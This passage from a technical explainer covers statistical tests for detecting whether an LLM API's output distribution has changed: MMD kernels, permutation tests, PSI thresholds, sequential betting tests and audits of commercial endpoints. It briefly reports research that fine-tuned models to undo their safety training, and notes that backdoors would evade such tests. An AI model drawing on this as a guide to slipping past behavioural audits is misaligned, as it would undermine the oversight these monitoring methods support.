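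If all the probability moves in the same direction, Wasserstein-1 equals the change in the average rating. It can also detect changes that don't change the average. For example, if 0.05 moves from "borderline" to each end of the scale, Wasserstein-1 is 0.20.

Wasserstein-1 also keeps growing after the f-divergences reach their maximum. In the earlier example of response lengths, it is one step of 100 words if every response moves up to the next group, and nine steps if every response moves to the group of 900 to 999 words.

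The analyst has to choose the distances between categories. Equal spacing implies that going from "unsafe" to "dangerous" is no worse than going from "very safe" to "safe", and an analyst who disagrees can space the ratings unevenly. If every pair of different categories is 1 apart, Wasserstein-1 equals total variation.

Taking the order of the categories into account makes shifts between nearby categories harder to detect. In this example, with 200 responses per batch and no shift, Wasserstein-1 averages about 0.14. The one-step shift gives a distance below this noise level, while the four-step shift gives nearly three times the noise level. For L2, the noise level is about 0.09, and both shifts exceed it.

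### Energy distance and MMD

Wasserstein-1 is easy to compute on a line, but with many dimensions the analyst has to solve an optimization problem to find the cheapest way of moving the probability. Energy distance needs only averages over pairs of responses:

energy distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and Y and Y′ from the test distribution. The formula compares the average distance between the batches with the average distances within them. On a line with steps of 1, it equals 2 Σ (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)², which gives the 0.02 and 0.08 in the table. Halving the probability moved halves Wasserstein-1 but cuts energy distance to a quarter.

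The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities instead of distances. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two outcomes are, and

squared MMD = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

This is large when responses are more similar to others in their own batch than to those in the other batch. Replacing the kernel with the negative distance, −‖x − y‖, gives the energy distance.

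Every valid kernel k(x, y) is the dot product of the feature vectors of x and y. The squared MMD is the squared L2 distance between the two batches' average feature vectors. Gao and colleagues use "MMD" for the squared quantity.

### Squared L2 as a special case

Suppose the kernel is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for all others. Its average over pairs of responses is then the probability that the two match, so

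squared MMD = Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ² − 2 Σ pᵢqᵢ = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

which is the squared L2 distance. Estimating it this way gives the collision count described earlier. Wang and colleagues derive AgentProv's statistic from such a kernel. Since there are finitely many combinations of template and tool choice, the test can detect any difference in tool choices given enough samples.

Choosing L2 therefore means choosing a kernel that treats all different outcomes as equally dissimilar. Other kernels give partial credit. If an amount δ moves from category i to category j, and each category has a similarity of 1 with itself, then

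squared MMD = 2δ² (1 − k(i, j))

For the five-point scale, one reasonable kernel is 1 minus a quarter of the number of steps between two ratings. With this kernel, the squared distance is 0.005 for the one-step shift and 0.02 for the four-step shift, while squared L2 is 0.02 for both.

A kernel can also distinguish shift A from shift B, which L2 cannot. If the analyst gives direct answers a similarity of 0.8 with answers that have a caveat, and 0 with invented tool results, the squared MMD is 0.0006 for shift A and 0.0032 for shift B. The f-divergences are also larger for B, but because invented results were rare. The squared MMD is larger for B because the analyst judged invented results to be nothing like direct answers, so it would still be larger if invented results and answers with a caveat had been equally common.

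### Why exact matching fails for free text

Long completions almost never repeat. Even if two 50-token completions had an independent 50% chance of agreeing on each token, the chance of agreeing on all 50 would be about 1 in 10¹⁵.

The usual statistics can detect a shift only if some completions repeat. In two batches of N completions that are all different, each completion adds 1/N to the L1 distance, so the total is always 2, its maximum. The corrected chi-squared statistic adds (1 − 0)² − 1 − 0 = 0 for each completion. The corrected L2 estimate is also 0, because no two completions match. These values stay the same however the analyst shuffles the batch labels, so a permutation test based on them can never detect a shift.

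A kernel that scores partial matches avoids this problem. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. "The bank was founded in 1972" and "The bank was established in 1972" match in five of six words, although an exact-match kernel would give them a score of 0. But "The old bank was founded in 1972" matches the first sentence only in its first word, because inserting "old" shifts every later word by one position.

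With the Hamming kernel, the squared MMD is proportional to the squared L2 distance between the two samples' token shares at each position, summed over positions. Common tokens repeat at a given position even when whole completions don't, so small samples contain enough matches to count.

However, this kernel doesn't capture which tokens occur together. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both models say "yes" half the time in each position, so their Hamming MMD is 0 even though they never give the same answer.

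### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues compared five tests in *Model Equality Testing*. The L1 and chi-squared tests count exact matches. The other three use the MMD with different kernels: the "one-hot" kernel, which checks for exact matches, the Hamming kernel, and a slower kernel that counts all the substrings two completions share.

Each experiment used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a random 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia in one of five languages. The model generated up to 50 tokens per completion at temperature 1 (sampling from its unmodified probabilities). The reference was one of five Llama or Mistral models at 32-bit precision (fp32). The alternatives were the same model at 16-bit (fp16), 8-bit or 4-bit precision, and a version with a watermark, which biases token choices so that software can recognize the text. The intended false-alarm rate was 5%.

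With an average of 10 samples per prompt, or 250 completions from each side, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, the highest of the five tests. In one set of results, it detected 4-bit quantization in 93% of simulations on the Wikipedia prompts, compared with 5% for the one-hot test. On programming prompts, the Hamming test detected it in 100% of simulations and the one-hot test in 77%. The one-hot test presumably did better on code because there are fewer ways to continue it, so more completions match exactly.

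Gao and colleagues kept the sample size at 250 and varied the maximum completion length from 1 to 50 tokens. The exact-match tests improved slightly up to about 5 tokens and then lost most of their power, whereas the Hamming and substring tests kept much more of theirs. Text kernels therefore help mainly when outputs are long.

The median also conceals large differences between models. The table shows the Hamming test's power with 10 samples per prompt, including three models from a supplementary experiment:

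| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The test detected a shift in 4% to 7% of simulations where nothing had changed. It could therefore barely distinguish the 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B from the originals at this sample size.

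The test was weakest at detecting fp16. Its power started low and rose slowly with more samples, while other tests eventually detected the change every time. Gao and colleagues infer that fp16 and fp32 differ in ways the Hamming kernel does not capture. This matters little to most users, since fp16 is a commonly accepted way to run a model, but the result shows that the best kernel for small samples may not be the best for large ones.

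Gao and colleagues tried a kernel that tolerates insertions, but it did worse. It uses Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. On Llama-3 8B its power was only about 0.15 for each of the changes in the table. The likely reason is its formula, e^(−distance), which gives completions ten edits apart a similarity of about 0.00005, so for long texts it is nearly the same as the one-hot kernel.

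The Hamming test also detected fine-tuning in more than half of the simulations after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

### The audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the Hamming test to 31 commercial endpoints that nine providers ran for four Llama models. Many APIs return text without token boundaries, so they compared completions character by character, which makes changes harder to detect. With 10 samples per prompt, the test's power to detect 4-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B falls from 0.93 with tokens to 0.38 with characters. With 50 samples per prompt, the power with characters rises to about 1.

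In their audit, Gao and colleagues treated both fp32 and fp16 as legitimate, so a test counted against an endpoint only if it rejected both. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions rejected it. They also tested the smaller models on programming and chat prompts. Each test cost at most $1.

The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, with a squared MMD of 0.03 in both cases. Its completions also looked less varied than the reference completions. The cause could be different sampling settings or different weights, because the Hamming test detects a drop in temperature from 1 to 0.5 every time.

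The other 20 endpoints might still have served modified models. In simulations of the full audit, the test always detected 4-bit versions, but it detected 8-bit versions of the two 8B models in only 0% and 12% of runs. It also rejected the unmodified fp32 weights of Llama-3.1 8B in 6% of runs, well above the intended 1%. Requiring half of the repetitions to agree partly protects against such errors.

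### False alarms and missed changes in later tests

Later work found more false alarms, mostly from differences that a user would not consider a new model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the character-level Hamming test on identical models on two kinds of GPU, with 10 prompts and 10 samples each. The intended false-alarm rate was 5%, but the actual rate was 14.2% for Llama, 13.8% for Mistral and 8.4% for Gemma. Their own test, which ranks each API response among 100 responses from a trusted copy, had rates of 9.4%, 5.8% and 6.0%, respectively.

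A permutation test on independent samples should reject identical distributions at most 5% of the time. The higher rate suggests that either the two GPUs produced slightly different distributions or the trials reused data in a way that broke this guarantee.

The Hamming test made a much larger error on Hugging Face's API for Mistral, where it reported a difference in every trial. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each response, which shifted all later characters by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rate of reported differences to 21.1%, close to the 18.8% of their own test. An auditor who uses the Hamming kernel should therefore strip leading spaces and other formatting from both batches first. Stripping does not help when the text itself changes, as in AgentProv's experiments, where a system prompt consisting of a single space triggered the test.

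Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concluding that such tests "cannot be fully trusted" because different software for running the same model can produce a large MMD. Their evidence is weak because they don't measure a false-alarm rate, and they cite Gao and colleagues for large distances at the provider Together.ai, although all four of its endpoints passed Gao and colleagues' audit.

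Their experiment on missed changes is more informative. They simulated a provider that sends only some requests to an 8-bit model and the rest to the original. When the share of substituted responses fell to 20%, the test's power dropped to about 5%, no better than chance. Power drops so sharply because the test uses the squared MMD. If a share w of the responses comes from another model, the difference between the average features shrinks to w times its full size, so the squared MMD shrinks to w² times its full size, or 4% at 20% substitution.

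Very small changes to the weights are also hard to detect with the Hamming test. Chauvin and colleagues tested 290 versions of five models, each slightly altered, for example by brief fine-tuning or a little random noise in the weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Hamming test scored 0.67, and a test on the log probabilities of a single token scored 0.92. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $146 a year with the Hamming test and $0.14 with the single-token test.

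If an API withholds log probabilities, shortening the output can make exact matching useful again. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. It then measures the total variation between the distributions of observed first tokens. At a budget of $2.20 a year, it had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the Hamming test. Total variation doesn't need to account for how similar the tokens are here, because only two or three different ones appear.

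### Stability Monitor: energy distance on first tokens

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that repeatedly samples an API to detect changes in its output distribution. The system makes 800 short requests, spread over a fixed set of prompts, and converts the first token of each response into an embedding. These embeddings form the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system computes the energy distance for each prompt and sums the results. It then runs a permutation test on the sum, shuffling only within prompts, and raises an alarm once the evidence accumulated over successive fingerprints is strong enough.

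With embeddings, a switch between two similar opening words counts as a smaller change than a switch between unrelated ones. It is unclear whether this improves detection, because Leshin and colleagues do not compare the embedding-based distance with squared L2. Squared L2 would also have plenty of matches to count, since first tokens repeat often.

They tested the system on a local endpoint by changing one thing at a time: the model family, the model version, the software that runs the model, the numerical precision or the temperature. Every change triggered an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint except a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints. That drop changes the output probabilities only slightly. For example, if one of two possible tokens has a probability of 0.70 at the higher temperature, it has a probability of 0.73 at the lower one. There were no false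 alarms, but they don't report how many unchanged fingerprints the test included, so the result puts no useful limit on the false-alarm rate. Three of the four authors work at VAIL, the company behind the system.

An energy distance has no natural unit, which makes a single value hard to interpret. To compare providers that host the same model, Leshin and colleagues measure each provider's distance from the pooled responses of all the others and divide it by the median of these distances. A provider with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the median provider is.

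In November 2025, the system monitored several providers of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. It raised no alarms for Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered one. Leshin and colleagues note that varied hardware can make it hard to distinguish a discrete change from constant instability. They confirmed the cause of one alarm, in December 2025, when the provider Parasail said it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

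## Testing whether a distance exceeds sampling noise

A permutation test uses the data to estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce, and it works with any distance measure. For some measures, a formula gives this directly when the batches are large.

### The permutation test

If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which responses carry the label "reference" and which carry the label "test". The analyst can therefore shuffle the labels to see what distances chance produces:

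1. Compute the distance between the reference batch and the test batch.
2. Pool the responses from both batches.
3. Deal the pool at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and compute the distance between those.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

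The result is the p-value, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a shift if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The added 1 counts the observed arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this makes the false-alarm guarantee hold for batches of any size. If there is no shift, the observed distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 distances, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the largest 50.

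A permutation test on very small batches can't produce a small p-value. There are only 20 ways to split six responses into two batches of three, and swapping the two batches leaves a symmetric distance unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use the procedure to test whether altering a prompt changes a model's responses. They compare the similarities among responses to the original prompt with the similarities between those responses and responses to the altered prompt. They shuffle the responses rather than the similarity scores, which matters because two scores that share a response are not independent. The test works with any non-negative measure of the gap between the two sets of scores, and they report the measured gap as the effect size alongside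 the p-value.

The p-value alone is a poor guide to the size of a shift, because it shrinks as the batches grow even if the shift is trivial. A high p-value is not evidence of stability either. Ba advises against concluding anything from a high p-value unless the test had at least 80% power to detect the smallest shift that matters.

Each shuffle must also repeat any search the analyst ran on the real data. With 20 independent features, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Using the largest difference over all 20 as the distance, and recomputing that maximum in every shuffle, reduces this chance to 5%. Ba instead recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × its rank/K, and reports that feature and all those before it. For independent features, this keeps the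 expected share of reports that are false to at most 5%. This guarantee is weaker, but it lets the test find more real shifts.

### Shuffling within prompts

When a study sends a fixed number of requests for each prompt, a permutation test should shuffle the batch labels only among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and each batch has 100 responses to each prompt. The difference between two such batches' overall refusal rates has a standard deviation of 0.03. Shuffling labels across prompts raises this to 0.05 because it also varies how many responses to each prompt land in each batch, which cannot happen in the real data. An observed difference of 0.08 is then 1.6 standard deviations, too small to report, instead of the correct 2.7.

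Shuffling within prompts also prevents an uneven mix of prompts from causing a false alarm on its own. If the test batch happens to contain more requests for the first prompt, every shuffled batch keeps that imbalance.

AgentProv and Stability Monitor both shuffle within prompts. Gao and colleagues shuffle all the prompt-completion pairs together, which is valid because they draw the prompts at random for each batch. In their main simulations, they instead set the threshold by repeatedly drawing two fresh batches from the reference model. They warn that permutation may have somewhat less power than this method, but fresh draws require continued access to the model.

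### When shuffling gives the wrong answer

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that without a shift, every reordering of the pooled responses is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but often fails for data from real use.

Suppose each batch has 200 requests, but they come from 40 users who each sent the same request five times. The batch then has only 40 independent observations, and the difference between two batches has five times the variance estimated by shuffling individual requests. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of nearly 40%. Shuffling by user, so that each user's requests stay together, corrects this, as does keeping only one request per user.

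Cached answers are an extreme case of the same problem. If a provider stores its answer to a prompt and returns it to everyone who repeats that prompt, 50 requests give only one independent sample. If the stored answer expires and the model generates a different one, the batches collected before and after may have nothing in common, and the p-value will be tiny even though the model hasn't changed. Identical long answers at a temperature well above zero are a warning sign of caching.

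Overlap between the batches can cause an error in the other direction. A bank's current customers usually include many people whose data it used to build its model, so the two samples are more alike than independent samples would be. For this reason, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) avoid a two-sample test in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* and treat the reference shares as fixed and known. This removes the need to model the overlap but ignores sampling error in the reference shares.

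### Null distributions for large batches

A null distribution is the distribution of a test statistic when there is no shift. For some measures it settles into a known shape as the batches grow, and the analyst can look up the threshold. The classic example is Pearson's statistic. For batches of n and m responses it is

Pearson's statistic = nm/(n + m) × Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)²/r̂ᵢ

where r̂ᵢ is the share of category i in the two batches combined. Without a shift, its distribution approaches the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of k − 1 squared, independent standard normal variables. For five categories, such a sum exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time, so 9.49 is the critical value.

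Dividing by r̂ᵢ lets the same critical value work for every p. As with the chi-squared divergence, the division makes the statistic's average without a shift depend only on the number of categories, k. Here that average is k − 1, and the shape of the limiting distribution does not depend on the shares either.

Squared L2 lacks this division. Multiplied by nm/(n + m), it approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, and the weights depend on p. Three distributions over five categories have very different critical values:

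| Shares of the five categories | Pearson's statistic | nm/(n + m) × squared L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 each | 9.49 | 1.90 |
| Running example: 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 | 9.49 | about 1.7 |
| 0.96, and 0.01 for each of the others | 9.49 | about 0.22 |

A threshold of 0.22 would raise a false alarm in most comparisons of two unchanged batches from the running example. A threshold of 1.7 would almost never raise one for the last distribution, but it would also miss many real shifts. Cosine distance has the same problem because, for small shifts, it is also approximately a sum of squares with weights that depend on p. A permutation test solves this problem for both measures because it draws the shuffled batches from a pool with the right shares.

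Ba derives the scaling for several divergences. In each case below, the statistic has the same limit as Pearson's:

| Measure | Statistic for two sampled batches |
|---|---|
| PSI | nm/(n + m) × PSI |
| KL | 2 × nm/(n + m) × KL |
| Jensen-Shannon | 8 × nm/(n + m) × Jensen-Shannon |

For Jensen-Shannon, Ba gives only the fixed-reference version, which has m in place of nm/(n + m). The table extends it to two samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) also derive chi-squared benchmarks for Jensen-Shannon and KL in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*.

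Mistakenly using the fixed-reference version to compare two sampled batches of equal size doubles the statistic. For PSI with five categories, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%, which Ba confirmed by simulation.

Ba's preferred test for deciding whether there has been any shift is the G-test, a likelihood-ratio test with the same chi-squared limit. It compares each batch with the pooled shares:

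G = 2n × KL(p̂‖r̂) + 2m × KL(q̂‖r̂)

When the batches are the same size, r̂ is the average of p̂ and q̂, and G is exactly 4n times the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A permutation test on the Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore equivalent to one on G in this case.

These limits are reliable only if every category has enough responses, and the usual rule is an expected count of at least 5 in each batch. In the running example, a batch of 200 has an expected count of 2 for invented tool results, so a permutation test is safer.

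### The fixed PSI thresholds

Banks commonly read a PSI below 0.10 as little change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as a reason to act. Potgieter and colleagues trace these cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not make them depend on the sample size or the number of categories.

The table uses the chi-squared limit to show what they mean in practice for 10 categories and two batches of equal size. Ba reproduces the critical values from earlier work, and the false-alarm rates follow from the same formula.

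| Responses per batch | 5% critical value of PSI | False-alarm rate at 0.10 | False-alarm rate at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.338 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.169 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.085 | 2% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Two samples of 100 responses each from an unchanged population have an average PSI of about 0.18, which counts as a moderate change on the industry scale. With 1,000 responses per batch, a calibrated test would detect a true PSI of 0.031 four times out of five, but the measured PSI would almost always fall in the scale's "little change" range.

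Potgieter and colleagues simulated the 0.25 threshold, above which a new model is required, with a fixed reference. With 10 equal categories, 50 customers and no shift, PSI exceeded the threshold in 24% of cases. The chi-squared formula predicts 19%, so it is somewhat inaccurate at an expected count of 5. When the true PSI was 0.1, only 0.03% of samples of 500 customers exceeded the threshold. They count this as a failure too, but that criticism is less convincing because a rule meant to act on a PSI above 0.25 should not trigger at 0.1. In small samples the cut-offs mostly measure noise. In large samples they measure the size of a shift reasonably well, though it remains unclear whether 0.25 is the size that matters to the bank.

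### Planning the number of responses

When there is a shift, Pearson's statistic approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. Its noncentrality is the amount by which the shift raises the statistic's average above k − 1:

noncentrality = nm/(n + m) × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/rᵢ

where rᵢ is the true pooled share. With 200 responses per batch in the running example, nm/(n + m) is 100. Shift A changes two categories with pooled shares of 0.58 and 0.27, so its noncentrality is 100 × (0.0016/0.58 + 0.0016/0.27) ≈ 0.9. For shift B the shares are 0.58 and 0.03, and the noncentrality is 5.6.

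The statistic therefore averages about 4.9 after shift A and 9.6 after shift B. It averages 4 when nothing has changed, and the critical value is 9.49. The power is about 10% for A and 44% for B. A team with batches of 200 would miss shift B more often than not, even though invented tool results had become five times as common.

Ba's formula for the noncentrality divides by the reference share instead of the pooled share. The difference is negligible for small relative changes, but for shift B the formula gives a noncentrality of 16.3 and a predicted power of over 90%, twice the realistic figure.

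To plan a study, the analyst reverses the calculation. A power of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5% requires a noncentrality of 7.8 with two categories, 11.9 with five and 15.7 with ten. For equal batches, the number of responses in each is twice the required noncentrality divided by Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/rᵢ:

| Shift | Σ (p − q)²/r | Responses per batch for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0087 | about 2,750 |
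| B | 0.056 | about 430 |

Testing fewer categories requires fewer responses. If the team decides in advance to test only the share of invented tool results, about 290 responses per batch are enough to detect shift B, but the test cannot detect shift A.

A large reference batch also reduces the number of test responses needed. With 10,000 reference responses, detecting shift A takes about 1,540 test responses instead of 2,750, but even a larger reference batch can't bring this below about 1,320. With fewer than about 1,430 reference responses, no number of test responses gives 80% power, so the team has to enlarge the reference batch first.

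Ba offers a different planning rule that requires far more data, about 7,100 responses per batch for shift A and 770 for shift B. It assumes that the analyst will divide the estimated KL divergence by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. Ba says elsewhere that this is not a valid test of whether a shift occurred, because the standard error goes to zero when there is no shift. The noncentrality is a better basis for choosing the sample size for the G-test that Ba recommends.

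### Allowing for shifts that do not matter

With enough data, all of these tests will detect even a shift too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore change the null hypothesis from "nothing has changed" to "no category's share has changed by more than δ". They compute Pearson's statistic against the fixed reference shares, find the tolerable shift with the largest noncentrality, and set the threshold so that even this shift rarely triggers a request for a new model. A second, larger tolerance determines when to monitor more closely.

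The worst tolerable shift can have a much higher noncentrality than a typical one, because the tolerance δ treats all categories alike while the statistic gives extra weight to rare ones. In the running example, δ can be at most 0.01, the share of the rarest category, because a larger δ would let the null hypothesis include negative shares. The worst case then doubles the share of invented tool results and has a noncentrality of 0.0139 per test response. Shift A has a noncentrality of only 0.0091, although it changes two categories by four times the tolerance. The test would therefore indicate a need for a new model after shift A less than 5% of the time, however large the test batch.

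Potgieter and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recommending a δ proportional to the standard error of a share, which shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples, the tolerance is 4 percentage points for a portfolio of 50 borrowers and 0.15 points for one of 10,000. But with such a small tolerance, a large bank would again get warnings about tiny shifts. To ignore shifts under one percentage point, the bank has to choose δ on that basis and accept what the statistic can detect with that tolerance.

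### Testing again and again

Monitoring usually means testing the data repeatedly, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If an analyst tests at the 5% level after each new batch, using all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that lets an auditor check the results any number of times. The test represents the evidence as a gambler's wealth, which starts at 1. In each round, the auditor sends the same new prompt to the baseline and current models, and a function scores each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, giving scores b and b′.

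Before seeing the scores, a small neural network φ has already placed the bet. Having learned from earlier rounds, it assigns a value between −0.5 and 0.5 to every possible score, aiming to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline model. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

If the models behave the same, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and report a shift as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole period. If the models differ and the network learns the difference, the wealth grows exponentially. At an average growth of 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts, and at 5%, after about 60.

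Richter and colleagues add a tolerance ε by dividing each multiplier by e^ε. They measure distance as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If that gap is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the same guarantee holds. Wasserstein-1 belongs to the same family of distances but uses a different set of functions.

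In the toxicity experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral to undo their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts as the alteration grew. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

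They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, all of which raised its average toxicity. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version tuned to refuse less. They set the tolerance ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings. All five versions exceeded this tolerance in every run of 4,000 prompts.

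For translation, the tolerance ε was the distance between Llama 3 8B with a plain prompt and the same model with worked examples in the prompt. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, exceeded this tolerance in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts. Its average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, was 0.297, compared with 0.168 for Llama with the plain prompt and 0.177 with the examples. Among the larger models, adding examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, almost the 0.123 of Aya-23-35B. The tolerance was therefore large, and the test detected no shift beyond it in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. This result is reasonable because changing the prompt affected the score about as much as changing the model.

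However, the tolerance ε is hard to interpret. Richter and colleagues found that the estimated distance for the altered models kept rising as the network got more training data, until they ran out of prompts. An ε based on a small sample may therefore be too low, and the test may then report differences that the auditor meant to allow. The test also needs independent rounds, so repeated users and cached answers are a problem here too. It is unlikely to detect a backdoor, which changes behaviour only on rare inputs.

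### Choosing prompts that make a change visible

A team can also need fewer responses if it chooses prompts on which a change has a large effect. B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore uses prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

A model computes a score for every token, and the temperature T determines how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring one. If the two leading tokens differ in score by g and the others are far behind, the leader has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). If the two are exactly tied and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, a difference that would take hundreds of thousands of responses to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it goes to 0.73, and at 0.001 to nearly 1. Without a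 near-tie, a low temperature hides the change, because the model always gives the same token before and after it.

B3IT looks for near-ties by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but the paper found many, which it attributes to rounding and small random variations in the servers' calculations. The search found at least one such prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints tested.

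The simplest test is to report a change if a token appears in one batch but not the other. With a two-way tie and only three test samples, all three will be the same token 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. In the experiments, total variation is therefore averaged over five prompts, with 50 reference samples and three test samples for each. Total variation is also noisy in samples this small, with a noise level of about 0.25 for a two-way tie, but the true distance rises to 0.5 when a change breaks the tie completely.

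B3IT reaches an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The next best method without access to probabilities, the Hamming test at temperature 0, reaches 0.88 and costs $67 a year, about 30 times as much. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 for models fine-tuned on a single example.

The team then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. It counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes the one case that a provider had announced. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The paper tentatively links two more cases to another announcement. The other five have no independent confirmation, so the experiment does not establish how often B3IT raises false alarms in live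 use.

B3IT is likely to miss faults that affect only some requests. The paper mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If 16% of responses come from a faulty server, total variation can rise by at most 0.16, which is less than B3IT's noise level with three samples. Detecting such a fault would take many more samples per prompt. Near-ties are also sensitive to harmless changes in the weights, so an alarm from B3IT is a reason to run a broader test of behaviour, with a tolerance suited to the application.

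## Confidence intervals for a distance

A confidence interval shows how large a shift might be, while a test indicates only whether there has been one. Teams also need intervals to compare shifts, for example to find out which of two updates changes a model less.

A 95% interval should contain the true distance in 95% of repetitions. The usual methods achieve this for large shifts but can fail badly for small ones.

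### Standard errors from the gradient

The delta method approximates the distance by a linear function over the range of the sampling errors. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the distance changes as each share changes. Let g be the gradient with respect to the reference shares and h the gradient with respect to the test shares. For batches of n and m independent responses,

variance of the estimated distance ≈ Var(g)/n + Var(h)/m

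Var(g) = Σ pᵢgᵢ² − (Σ pᵢgᵢ)²

Var(h) has the same form, with qᵢ and hᵢ. If every reference response gets the score gᵢ of its type, Var(g) is the variance of those scores. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

For squared L2, differentiating Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² gives

gᵢ = 2(pᵢ − qᵢ) and hᵢ = −2(pᵢ − qᵢ)

For cosine distance, let s be the cosine similarity. Raising pᵢ changes both the product p·q and the length ‖p‖, so the gradients have two terms:

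gᵢ = s pᵢ/‖p‖² − qᵢ/(‖p‖‖q‖)

hᵢ = s qᵢ/‖q‖² − pᵢ/(‖p‖‖q‖)

Here Σ pᵢgᵢ is zero, because stretching p without turning it leaves the cosine distance unchanged.

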